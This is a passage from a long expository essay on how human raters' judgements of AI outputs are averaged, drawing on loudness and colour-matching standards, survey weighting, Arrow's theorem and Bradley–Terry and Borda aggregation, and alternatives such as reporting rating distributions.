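4. The level is the one at the centre of the listener's head, measured with the listener absent.
5. The listener uses both ears.
6. The listeners are "otologically normal", which roughly means that they have healthy ears, and are 18 to 25 years old.

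It is easy to read the age limit back into the 1933 experiment, but Fletcher and Munson didn't report their observers' ages.

The sixth condition leaves out children, everyone over 25, and young people with hearing loss. The other five leave out most everyday listening, such as hearing a television in a room with echoes or holding a telephone to one ear. *Modeling the ISO 226:2023 Equal-Loudness-Level Contours by Standardized Loudness Methods* (Sottek, Lobato and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard now states explicitly that it covers only pure tones, because there are too few data on other sounds. The main benefit of writing the conditions down is that a hearing-aid designer whose customers are mostly over 70 can see at once that the contours don't describe those customers' hearing.

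The listeners in the underlying experiments don't quite fit the description, though. According to Suzuki and colleagues, most were between 17 and 25, but one of the studies behind the current contours included people up to 30, and another didn't report ages.

### How the average changed

In 1956 D. W. Robinson and R. S. Dadson published equal-loudness contours from experiments with up to 90 people aged 16 to 63, and these became the international standard in 1961. In the 1980s, other researchers began to get different results. By the time Suzuki and colleagues reviewed the evidence, newer measurements of low tones differed from the 1956 contours by up to about 15 decibels. *Full Revision of International Standards for Equal-Loudness Level Contours (ISO 226)* (2003), an announcement by the Japanese research institute AIST, notes that 15 decibels is a thirtyfold difference in sound energy.

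The 2003 edition replaced the British data with results from 12 studies, about 40% of them by volume from Japan. The new contours were closer to the 1933 ones in some respects. *Equal-loudness-level contours for pure tones* (2004), which describes how researchers derived them, reports some overall similarity to Fletcher and Munson's contours at middle frequencies, up to 60 phons. At 40 phons the two sets agree closely over a wide range of frequencies, which is fortunate because A-weighting, the usual setting on sound level meters, comes from the 1933 contour at that level. So at 40 phons, eleven observers of unknown age gave a better result than a much larger group whose ages were recorded.

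The choice of listeners probably doesn't explain the 1956 error. Robinson and Dadson also measured the faintest tones people could hear, and those results agree well with recent studies. Suzuki and colleagues used them in the new standard. If the listeners' hearing was ordinary, the error more likely came from how the experimenters obtained the loudness matches.

The cause of the error is less clear. The 1956 experimenters varied the level of the reference tone, while most of the recent studies fixed the reference and varied the other tone. Matches drift towards the middle of the range the experimenter offers, so this difference could shift the result. But two other early studies also fixed the reference, and their contours don't fit the recent data either.

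The recent data also show a small peak in the contours between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz, where people need a few more decibels to hear a tone as equally loud. Fletcher and Munson tested no tones in that range, and Robinson and Dadson tested only one, so both studies missed the peak. Testing more people on the same tones would not have revealed it.

When evaluators of AI outputs describe their raters, readers learn whom the average is meant to represent, but not whether the procedure was sound. If the range of examples or the order of presentation shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, the average will still be wrong, even for a perfectly specified population.

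The standard has since stabilised. Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024) report in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition* that the latest revision moved the contours by at most 0.6 decibels. The revision accounted for a slightly lower hearing threshold at 20 hertz, corrected an exponent in the formula, and dealt with rounding. But other standards still use older contours. Sottek and colleagues tested three standard methods of calculating loudness against the 2023 contours. The method designed to fit the 1987 edition, which still used the 1956 data, was typically off by 5.6 decibels, compared with 1.6 for the best of the three.

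### The standard observer for colour

Colour engineers have a standard rater too. In a colour-matching experiment, a person adjusts a mixture of three coloured lights until it looks the same as a test light. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) used such matches to define a standard observer. This observer is a set of three curves that an engineer can use to calculate three numbers for any light. Two lights with the same three numbers should look the same to the standard observer under the same viewing conditions.

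CIE explains that a standard set of curves lets people compare measurements made at different times and places. It also specifies that the 1931 observer represents people with normal colour vision looking at a small patch of colour. CIE added another observer in 1964 for larger patches.

The 1931 observer has a known error in one of its three curves, which dates from 1924 and describes how strongly the eye responds to each wavelength. The vision scientist Stockman shows that the laboratory results behind that curve varied widely, and that the average the committee chose had a large error. According to Stockman, this choice still causes problems a century later. Even a correct average would hide sizeable differences between people, so two colours that match for the standard observer may not match for someone looking at a real display.

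The CIE has published better curves, but the lighting magazine LD+A (2022) reports that the industry has hardly adopted them and still mostly uses the 1931 observer because changing a measure takes so much effort. Manufacturers can agree on whether a lamp meets its specification even if the observer behind it is slightly wrong, but they would lose that agreement if they switched to a better observer at different times. A widely used panel of human raters for AI output could become just as hard to replace.

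### Averaging on different scales

Specifying the population doesn't determine which quantity to average. For example, Fletcher and Munson calculated a loudness level of 40 for a dynamo hum, and 79 after amplification. The average depends on whether we use the levels, the calculated loudness, or the intensity of the matching reference tone.

| Quantity averaged | Quiet hum | Loud hum | Average | Average as a loudness level |
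|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness level | 40 | 79 | 59.5 | 60 |
| Calculated loudness | 1,009 | 16,070 | 8,540 | 71 |
| Intensity of the matching tone (zero level = 1) | 10,000 | 79 million | 40 million | 76 |

The last column differs because each equal increase in level multiplies loudness and intensity, so the loud hum outweighs the quiet one on those scales. All three answers are valid, but a report that gives only "the average" could mean any of them.

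The same thing happens when we average over people. Two of the 1933 observers, CK and DH, gave matches about 11 decibels apart for the same low tone. Averaging their matches in decibels gives a result almost 3 decibels lower than averaging their intensities. That gap is larger than the probable error Fletcher and Munson reported for the whole group. They used the median, which largely avoids the problem because, with an odd number of raters, the middle rater is the same person on every scale.

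The same choice arises with leaderboards. Suppose half of all users have no preference between two models, and the other half prefer model A by 10 to 1. Model A then wins 50% of comparisons in one group and 91% in the other, for an average of 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 150 Elo points. But the leads within the two groups are 0 and 400 points, and their average of 200 corresponds to a win rate of 76%. To predict A's share of the votes, an evaluator should average the win rates.

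### Making raters interchangeable

If all raters gave the same answers, it wouldn't matter whom the evaluator averaged. Some evaluators try to get raters to agree by giving them detailed instructions and training. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two aims that instructions can have. In descriptive annotation, evaluators encourage raters to give their own views, so the results work like a survey of individual beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, evaluators ask raters to apply one view set out in the guidelines.

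A descriptive question about the summaries of the bridge article would be "How useful is this summary to you?" Tom could then mark summary A down for leaving out the cost. Prescriptive guidelines might list five facts that a good summary must include and require raters to take off a point for each missing one. If the cost isn't on the list, Tom has to ignore its omission.

The right choice depends on how the evaluator will use the answers. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for building a content moderation system, since these encode a single view of what counts as hate. Differences between raters are then mostly errors in applying the guidelines, and averaging or voting can reduce them. Descriptive questions ask for raters' own views, so the differences are part of the result, and the average depends on who took part.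 When raters follow strict guidelines, the average shows how well the outputs meet those guidelines. That may be what the evaluator wanted to know, but presenting it as what people like is a mistake, because whoever wrote the guidelines chose what counts as quality.

Even careful training doesn't make raters fully interchangeable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces parts of a 2023 study by Haber and colleagues as a model of good reporting. In that study, 14 screened and trained raters applied extensive guidelines for identifying online attacks to 15,000 comments, with three raters per comment. They were told to follow the guidelines rather than their own beliefs. All three agreed on whether a comment contained an attack in only 49.4% of cases, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.31. People wrote the comments, but raters who apply a rule to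 AI outputs have to make similar decisions about borderline cases.

Some researchers select raters who already agree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose raters for training GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%. Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of raters who largely agreed with experts. This selection removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who hold a minority view. The population is then "online workers who agree with our experts" rather than "online workers", and honest researchers would describe it that way.

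### Weighting a sample to a population

Evaluators who want people's own views can borrow a method from opinion polls. If a group is too small in the sample, each of its members counts for more. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give each rater in group s the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the raters. Suppose half of a newspaper's readers care about the cost of repairs, as Tom does, but only three of the nine raters do. The weight for these three is 0.5 / 0.333, or 1.5, and the weight for the other six is 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. If the three give summary A a 2 and the six give it a 4, the ordinary average is 3.33 and the weighted average is 3.0, as it would be with equal numbers of each.

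Eckman and colleagues tested the idea on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of rater, one more likely than the original raters to find a tweet offensive and one less likely. They then trained language models on labels from balanced and unbalanced groups. To correct the imbalance when a tweet had six labels from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, they used those three twice.

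Models trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference between the two types. With the correction, the models did about as well as those trained on balanced labels. Accuracy at predicting whether a tweet was offensive hardly differed, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the problem. The correction didn't help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, perhaps because hate speech was rare, but it seemed to help on the ambiguous ones.

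This simulation was favourable to weighting because the three sensitive raters were a random draw from all sensitive people. In a real study, the few older people who do paid rating work online may be unlike most people their age, and giving them more weight won't change that. Weighting also makes the average less precise, because counting three people's answers twice doesn't add three more opinions. By a standard formula from survey research, the nine weighted raters in the newspaper example give an average only about as precise as eight unweighted ones. This loss is small but grows as the weights become more unequal. Weighting also can't make up for a group with no raters.

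Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied weighting to a leaderboard on a large scale. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each talked to two unnamed models at once, on a topic of their choice, for at least three turns and then compared them. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country, and adjusted the scores to census data:

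θ_pop = θ + (A + E + P) / √3

Here θ is an AI model's general score from an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. A is the average adjustment to that score across age groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. E and P are the same averages for ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single adjustment. The weights matter because the AI models' ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups.

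The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, and it averages scores before calculating win rates. In the example of the two user groups, it would give model A a win rate of 76%, although the model would actually receive 70% of the votes. The two figures are close when groups differ only slightly. The study also didn't weight by gender, education or income, and all its participants had signed up with Prolific. Even so, readers can tell whom the scores are meant to represent, which they can't do with votes from anonymous visitors.

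### Who the raters are

Most papers report much less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers at language-technology conferences. The model's answers matched carefully checked human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

| Detail reported | Tasks in 2018–2021 | Tasks in 2022–2025 |
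|---|---|---|
| Raters' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Raters' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Training for the task | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Full guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |

Reporting has improved, but the figures for education probably overstate how much. The researchers told the language model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. The share of tasks with such raters rose from 19.2% to 37.2%, while the share that used only crowdsourced workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%. Average scores from 2019 and 2025 may therefore come from quite different groups of people, even if the question was the same. Reporting was less complete for tasks in which people judged the output of AI models than for tasks that created datasets.

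In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts. Of these, 29% gave no information about the raters' backgrounds, and 65% didn't name a recruitment platform. Among the papers that described their raters, half used experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors, who may have had an interest in the result. The median number of raters was three. Eleven observers were too few for Fletcher and Munson to determine the average normal ear, so an average of three people is weak evidence about readers in general, even when a paper describes the raters well.

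Larger studies can have the same problem with individual outputs. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gender, age and education of its 115 raters. For instance, 46% were 45 or older and only 6% were between 35 and 44, so a reader could reweight the answers accordingly. But the raters made just 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per text. The score of any one text therefore usually depends on two or three people, who may not match the published profile of the whole group.

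## The case for reporting disagreement instead of one average

Recruiting more raters, or weighting them to match a census, brings a panel's average closer to the population's, but critics of averaging argue that for some questions the population's average isn't worth estimating. Suppose a chatbot answers a complaint with a joke. Half the readers find it very funny, half find it insulting, and they would still disagree after rereading it. An average of 3 out of 5 would make the joke look mildly amusing, though no reader found it so.

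Researchers who hold this view call it perspectivism and apply it mainly to matters such as tone, humour, offence and political balance, where more than one answer can be valid. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a weak form, which takes account of several perspectives only while people label the data, and a strong form, in which the model's output should also reflect them.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) turns the view into a statistical model. It replaces the usual single true value for item j with a separate value μ_ij for each rater i, which plays the same role as q_i(x) in the earlier model. The model keeps error as a separate term, so a perspectivist can still say that a rater misread the question.

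Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that fitting one model to many people's choices produces a "mythical" user. Fletcher and Munson's typical listener was also imaginary, but engineers still found it useful, so critics of averaging have to show that an imaginary rater of AI outputs can mislead.

### What averaging can invent

If half the raters want answers of 100 words and half want 500, the average preferred length is 300 words, which no rater prefers. Whether a 300-word answer is bad depends on how tolerant the raters are. If each rater gives a 5 to their preferred length, a 1 to the other group's and a 2 to 300 words, the short and long answers both average 3 and the 300-word answer averages 2. If the raters would instead give 300 words a 4, that answer scores highest. The average preferred length is 300 in both cases, so an evaluator who sees only that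 average can't tell which case applies.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates a similar population. It divides 60 artificial raters equally into three groups, with preferences set for concise answers of 20–35 words, technical answers of 40–60 words, or detailed answers of 60–90 words. The midpoints of these ranges average about 51 words, which would suit only the technical group. The simulation can show how a method affects such groups, but not whether real raters form them.

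Averaging can also change the shape of a result. Five raters might judge summaries of the bridge article by how many facts are missing. The first rejects a summary when one fact is missing, the second when two are missing, and so on up to five. The share who accept the summary then falls by 20 percentage points with each missing fact, from 100% to 0%. Each rater's answer changes only once, from yes to no, but the steady decline in the average suggests that every missing fact makes a summary a little less acceptable. The pooled answers in the 1933 loudness data were misleading in the same way.

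In 1956 the psychologist W. K. Estes worked out when this happens. As the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains, a curve keeps its shape under averaging if each constant that differs between people either stands alone or multiplies something that is the same for everyone. The curve a + bx + cx² therefore keeps its shape, but a + b·e^(−cx) doesn't, because c is inside the exponent. Steps don't keep their shape either, because each rater's switching point is inside the function.

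The chapter illustrates the danger of averaging with 100 simulated learners. Each one guesses for a while, then suddenly begins to improve at a steady rate. Their average improves smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner does.

Averaging the raters' switching points sometimes gives a better average. The five raters switch at an average of three missing facts, and a curve with a sharp step at three has the right shape, although it has the right position for only one rater. However, the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* warns that a smooth curve often explains apparent jumps just as well, and that only a very large number of observations can show whether the steps are real.

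Pooling groups can reverse a result. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Yet women had the higher admission rate in all four departments that the textbook chapter lists. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the same way, an AI model could get higher scores than its rival from both strict and lenient raters but have a lower overall average, if strict raters judged a larger share of its outputs than of its rival's.

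### When majorities go in a circle

An evaluator could avoid averages and let the majority decide. Suppose Ines, Tom and a third rater, Olga, rank three replies to the complaint:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Brief | Warm | Funny |
| Tom | Warm | Funny | Brief |
| Olga | Funny | Brief | Warm |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief reply to the warm one, two prefer the warm reply to the funny one, and two prefer the funny reply to the brief one. Whichever reply the evaluator picks, two raters would prefer another. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

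A Bradley–Terry model would hide the cycle. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score, as they would if no rater had a preference.

If every ranking is equally likely, the majority preferences of three raters over three replies form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows, even under a model in which some replies are more popular than others. But a cycle among mediocre replies does no harm if one reply beats all the rest.

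Could a cleverer rule avoid the problem? In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might reasonably meet:

1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
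3. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
4. There is no one person whose preferences the group must always follow.
5. The group's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y, and not on where they place other options.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Arrow thought that the strength of one person's preference can't be compared with the strength of another's, so he left strength out. The theorem also assumes that people might hold any ranking. If every rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length, majority voting among an odd number of raters can't produce a cycle. The median rater's ideal is then the clear winner, but it may not please everyone. If 51 raters want 100 words and 50 want 500, the winner is 100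 words.

Rating scales are another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, because a grade contains more information than a rank. Ordering options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once restated for grades. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar impossibility result applies if people have very different thresholds for the same grade. So an evaluator who chooses pair comparisons to avoid differences in strictness loses information about how strongly raters prefer one output to another. Grades restore that information only if Ines and Tom mean the same thing by "good".

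### What pooled comparisons measure

Leaderboards and reward models turn many people's comparisons into one ranking, so they must break at least one of Arrow's conditions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule these systems follow when the data contain hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater is.

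They proved that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the pooled choices put options in the order of their Borda count. This is the average probability that an option beats another option in the set:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a beats b)

The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that ordering options by score is the same as ordering them by actual average win rate. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each option equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each option have any score.

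A high win rate needn't mean a high average value to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the high-income users make up 80% and each lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the others each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then gives users an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But answers that leave it out would win 80% of comparisons, so training on them would teach the chatbot not to mention it.

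The Borda count can pick the wrong answer even when the majority is right. Suppose 60% of raters want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and the set also includes a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the long answer. The majority values the short answer at 1, the long one at 0.1 and the paraphrase at 0. The minority values the short answer at 0, the long one at 1 and the paraphrase at 0.9.

| Answer | Average value | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against paraphrase | Average win rate |
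|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 0.46 | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Paraphrase | 0.36 | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The short answer has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the long answer gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, because everyone prefers it to its paraphrase. Without the paraphrase, the short answer would come first. This could easily happen in practice, because developers often compare answers drawn from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

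Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count orders options by average value if raters' departures from that average are independent across options and equally spread for each (plus a mild technical condition). Pooled scores are therefore safe when disagreement behaves like noise. The paraphrase violates independence because anyone who likes the long answer also likes its paraphrase.

The Borda count also has the advantage of favouring answers that most people find acceptable over those that please some and offend others. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Ignoring strong preferences hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

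### How later work has used the result

Pooled votes, however many, cannot in general recover the average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that two equally common types of rater with opposite tastes produce a 50–50 vote, and so does a population with no preference.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much value this can lose. They put each rater's values between 0 and 1 and used β to measure how reliably raters choose what they value more. At a β of 10, a rater picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their values differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1. If each rater makes only one comparison, any method will, for some populations, achieve at most about 2/β of the best possible average value, which is a fifth when β is 10. When β is large, the Borda count can achieve only about half that. They note that this matters for public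 leaderboards as well as for training. But these are worst cases, and the loss with a real panel may be much smaller.

More information about each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. To do this, evaluators would need to record which comparisons came from the same rater.

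Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time a rater takes instead. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. If one rater picks the short answer in two seconds and another picks the long one after twenty, the vote is tied, but the short answer probably has the higher average value. They prove that choices and times together can recover the average strength of preference, even from anonymous raters who each choose once.

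The method worked on simulated data and on an existing set of choices between rewards at different times. It can't yet be used on the usual AI training data, which don't include response times. It also assumes all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, so it would make a cautious rater look indifferent. Evaluators would have to allow for reading time too, since a 500-word answer takes longer to read than a short one, however much the rater likes it.

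Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop showed that the combined scores also depended on information the model didn't have.

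They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 13.4% for the best version of the new method. The new method was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, and differences in taste may be harder to detect.

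### What to report instead

The simplest alternative is to publish the distribution of ratings. The evaluator keeps every rating, with an anonymous code for the rater, and reports the share of raters who gave each score. For the joke, 45% might have given a 5, 10% a 3 and 45% a 1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting how widely the answers spread as well as a coefficient of agreement.

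Researchers can also test whether a model predicts the distribution of ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research competitions that use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each rating. A model that predicts a 3 from everyone gets the joke's average exactly right, but its distance is 45 + 90 + 45 = 180 points out of a possible 200.

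An evaluator can also choose groups of raters before seeing the results, recruit enough people from each, and report a score and margin of error for every group. A developer could then pick the model whose lowest group score is highest, so that high scores from one group can't make up for low scores from another.

Age or gender may not be the right way to divide raters, though. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites evidence that when information about raters improves predictions, the gain often comes from learning individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. Some researchers therefore group raters by how they answer. These groups fit the data better, but they are harder to describe or to match to census data.

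A third option is to model each rater. The developer collects several judgements from each person and trains one model on all the judgements, with a small adjustable part for each rater. The model then predicts how each rater would judge a new output. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), these models have matched or beaten models trained on combined labels at tasks such as detecting hate speech.

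*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several types of perspectivist model, which predict individual raters' answers, on a large collection of datasets. The models were generally less accurate for raters who tended to disagree with others, the people who need such models most. Raters who had labelled more items were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more answers from an unusual rater may not improve the predictions.

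Models of individual raters let developers choose a jury. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a system for decisions such as whether a comment is toxic. A developer specifies who sits on the jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would judge the comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one set of jurors. The verdict is still an aggregate, but the developer has to state whose views count and can see how a different jury would have decided.

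Finally, a developer can choose the voting rule deliberately. Copeland's rule counts how many others each option beats in a majority vote, so it correctly picks the short answer in the paraphrase example. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds this rule and others into the training of reward models.

Another rule, maximal lotteries, always picks an option that beats all the others, as the short answer does. If there is no such option, it picks at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the result on average. For the cycle of three replies, it gives each a one-in-three chance. Gölz and colleagues found that this rule achieves the best possible worst case. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models.

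A 60% majority that prefers short answers would still get its way every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for outputs in proportion to the population's preferences, which here would mean a short answer 60% of the time. Random choice keeps both kinds of answer in use but often gives people the one they don't want. A chatbot could avoid this by asking users how long its answer should be.

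### What defenders of averages reply

Defenders of averaging point out that even with the full distribution of ratings, whoever has to print one summary or release one model must still weigh Tom's wishes against those of Ines. An average at least does this in a way that others can repeat. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sides with the critics but concedes part of this point, acknowledging that including more perspectives does not by itself solve the problem of combining them.

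But needing one decision is no reason to hide the votes behind it, since an evaluator can publish both. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also notes that several answers to the same prompt may be acceptable. When they are, disagreement about which is best matters much less than the votes suggest, and an average of preferences won't show this.

Small groups are a more practical difficulty. If 60% of a group of 20 prefer model A, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below half. With 500 people, the margin is about 4 points. An evaluator who tests 22 groups for differences should also expect about one to look significant by chance.

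The problem is worse for individuals, because a model fitted to one person's few answers partly fits that person's mistakes. Half a century after Estes warned about average curves, *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compared the risks of relying on averages with those of relying on individual results.

Defenders of averaging also argue that some disagreement is error. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies a task where people decide how two pieces of text are connected, for example by cause or by contrast. Some of the variation in their answers comes from misreading, and researchers have not linked it to demographic differences. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters have no preference but answer because the form requires it. Publishing the distribution would present those answers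 as points of view.

Asking raters for their reasons can help separate views from errors. Tom can explain that he marked summary A down because it leaves out the cost, and a reader can disagree about whether the cost matters. But a rater who says summary B gives the right reopening date has made a mistake, and would probably withdraw the answer after checking the article.

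## Whether AI outputs share one quality that a reference can match

A reference setting is a single number, so matching assumes that a single number can express what Ines or Tom thinks of a summary. The reasons they give for their answers don't show whether it can.

Loudness meets this assumption well. In Fletcher and Munson's 1933 experiment, the reference tone varied only in intensity. It also differed in pitch from the tone under test, but they asked observers only which tone was louder. People can usually set pitch aside when they judge loudness, though a large difference in pitch makes this harder. No observer had to decide how much extra loudness would make up for a lower pitch.

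A rater choosing the better of two summaries may have to weigh one quality against another. If one summary is more accurate and the other reads better, the choice depends on how much accuracy the rater would give up for style. The evaluator could instead ask which summary is more accurate. That is closer to asking which of two tones is louder, but the evaluator would learn only about accuracy, not overall quality.

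People's preferences seem to depend on several attributes. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) took 5,074 pairs of long answers to questions, each pair with a human preference, and scored the answers on nine attributes. They then fitted a model to predict the preferred answer from the differences in scores. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41) and conciseness (0.17). The model picked the answer people preferred 68% of the time, about as often as the language model GPT-4o did. Relevance had a negative weight, which is a reason to interpret the individual weights cautiously.

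### Two attributes and three raters

Suppose that a rater's opinion of a text depends on just two attributes, each scored from 0 to 10:

quality = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × style

The weight w shows how much the rater cares about accuracy. An AI system's summary scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style. The reference is a series of texts whose accuracy varies while their style stays at 6. The match is the accuracy, a, at which the two are equally good:

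w × a + (1 − w) × 6 = w × 8 + (1 − w) × 4

a = 8 − 2 × (1 − w) / w

| Weight on accuracy (w) | Quality of the summary | Match when the reference's style is 6 | Match when the reference's style is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 8 |

With the better-written reference, the matches range from 0 to 7.5, even though the raters make no errors and agree on how accurate and well written each text is. To the rater who cares mostly about style, the summary would seem as good as the reference only if the reference had no accuracy at all. The three matches average 4.5, which isn't close to any of them.

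With a reference whose style is 4, style no longer affects the comparison, and all three raters match at 8. That number is only the summary's accuracy. The raters still judge the summary's quality differently, as the quality column shows. The agreement that supporters of matching hope for is therefore weak evidence that a match has measured quality, because the choice of reference may have removed what the raters disagree about.

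### Five possible references for text

The Vienna engineers wanted a reference that covers a wide range, resembles the test items, is reproducible, and is easy to measure and interpret. At least five things could serve as an adjustable reference for text, but none meets all these requirements.

| Reference | Range | Resembles AI outputs | Reproducible | Easy to measure | Easy to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
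| Planted errors | From the clean text downwards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best of n samples | Narrow | Yes | With open models | Yes | Partly |
| Models of graded size | Wide, but in coarse steps | Yes | With open models | Yes | Partly |
| Hours of expert work | Wide | Partly | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Unlimited | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The editor's summaries with missing facts are an example of planted errors. Anyone can store the texts and count the errors. But errors differ in importance, so a count of three means little without a list of them, and a reader may overlook an error, unlike a loud noise.

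The effect of a flaw can also depend on what other flaws the output has. Rothauser and colleagues were astonished to find that adding noise to their vocoder's output made it no worse to listeners until the noise was only about 6 decibels weaker than the speech. Similarly, a deliberately inserted error might spoil a good summary but make little difference to a bad one.

The kind of error also matters. When Jahan and colleagues altered answers to test an AI judge, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting human preferences fell by about 11% with small misspellings but by 3% with substituted synonyms. There seems to be no study in which people matched AI-written text to a series with counted errors.

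For a best-of-n reference, a program draws n answers from one language model and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. Suppose the scorer always picks the answer the rater would like best, and the output under test is better than a share u of the model's ordinary answers. All n answers are then worse than the output with probability uⁿ. At the match this probability is one half, so

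n = ln(½) / ln(u)

An output better than 90% of the model's answers matches the best of about 7, and one better than 99% matches the best of 69. Real scorers make mistakes, and a large n favours answers they overrate. In 2021 Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI compared the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that could search the web, with single answers from the same model. People preferred the best of 64 in 68% of comparisons. The extra computing therefore covered only a narrow range of quality, and an output much better than the best of 64 would have no match within it.

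Some developers publish families of models in several sizes, and anyone who downloads them can reproduce the reference. But the sizes are far apart. Llama 3, for instance, was released with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and nothing in between. A larger model may also contain more knowledge, write differently and give longer answers, so size can change several attributes at once.

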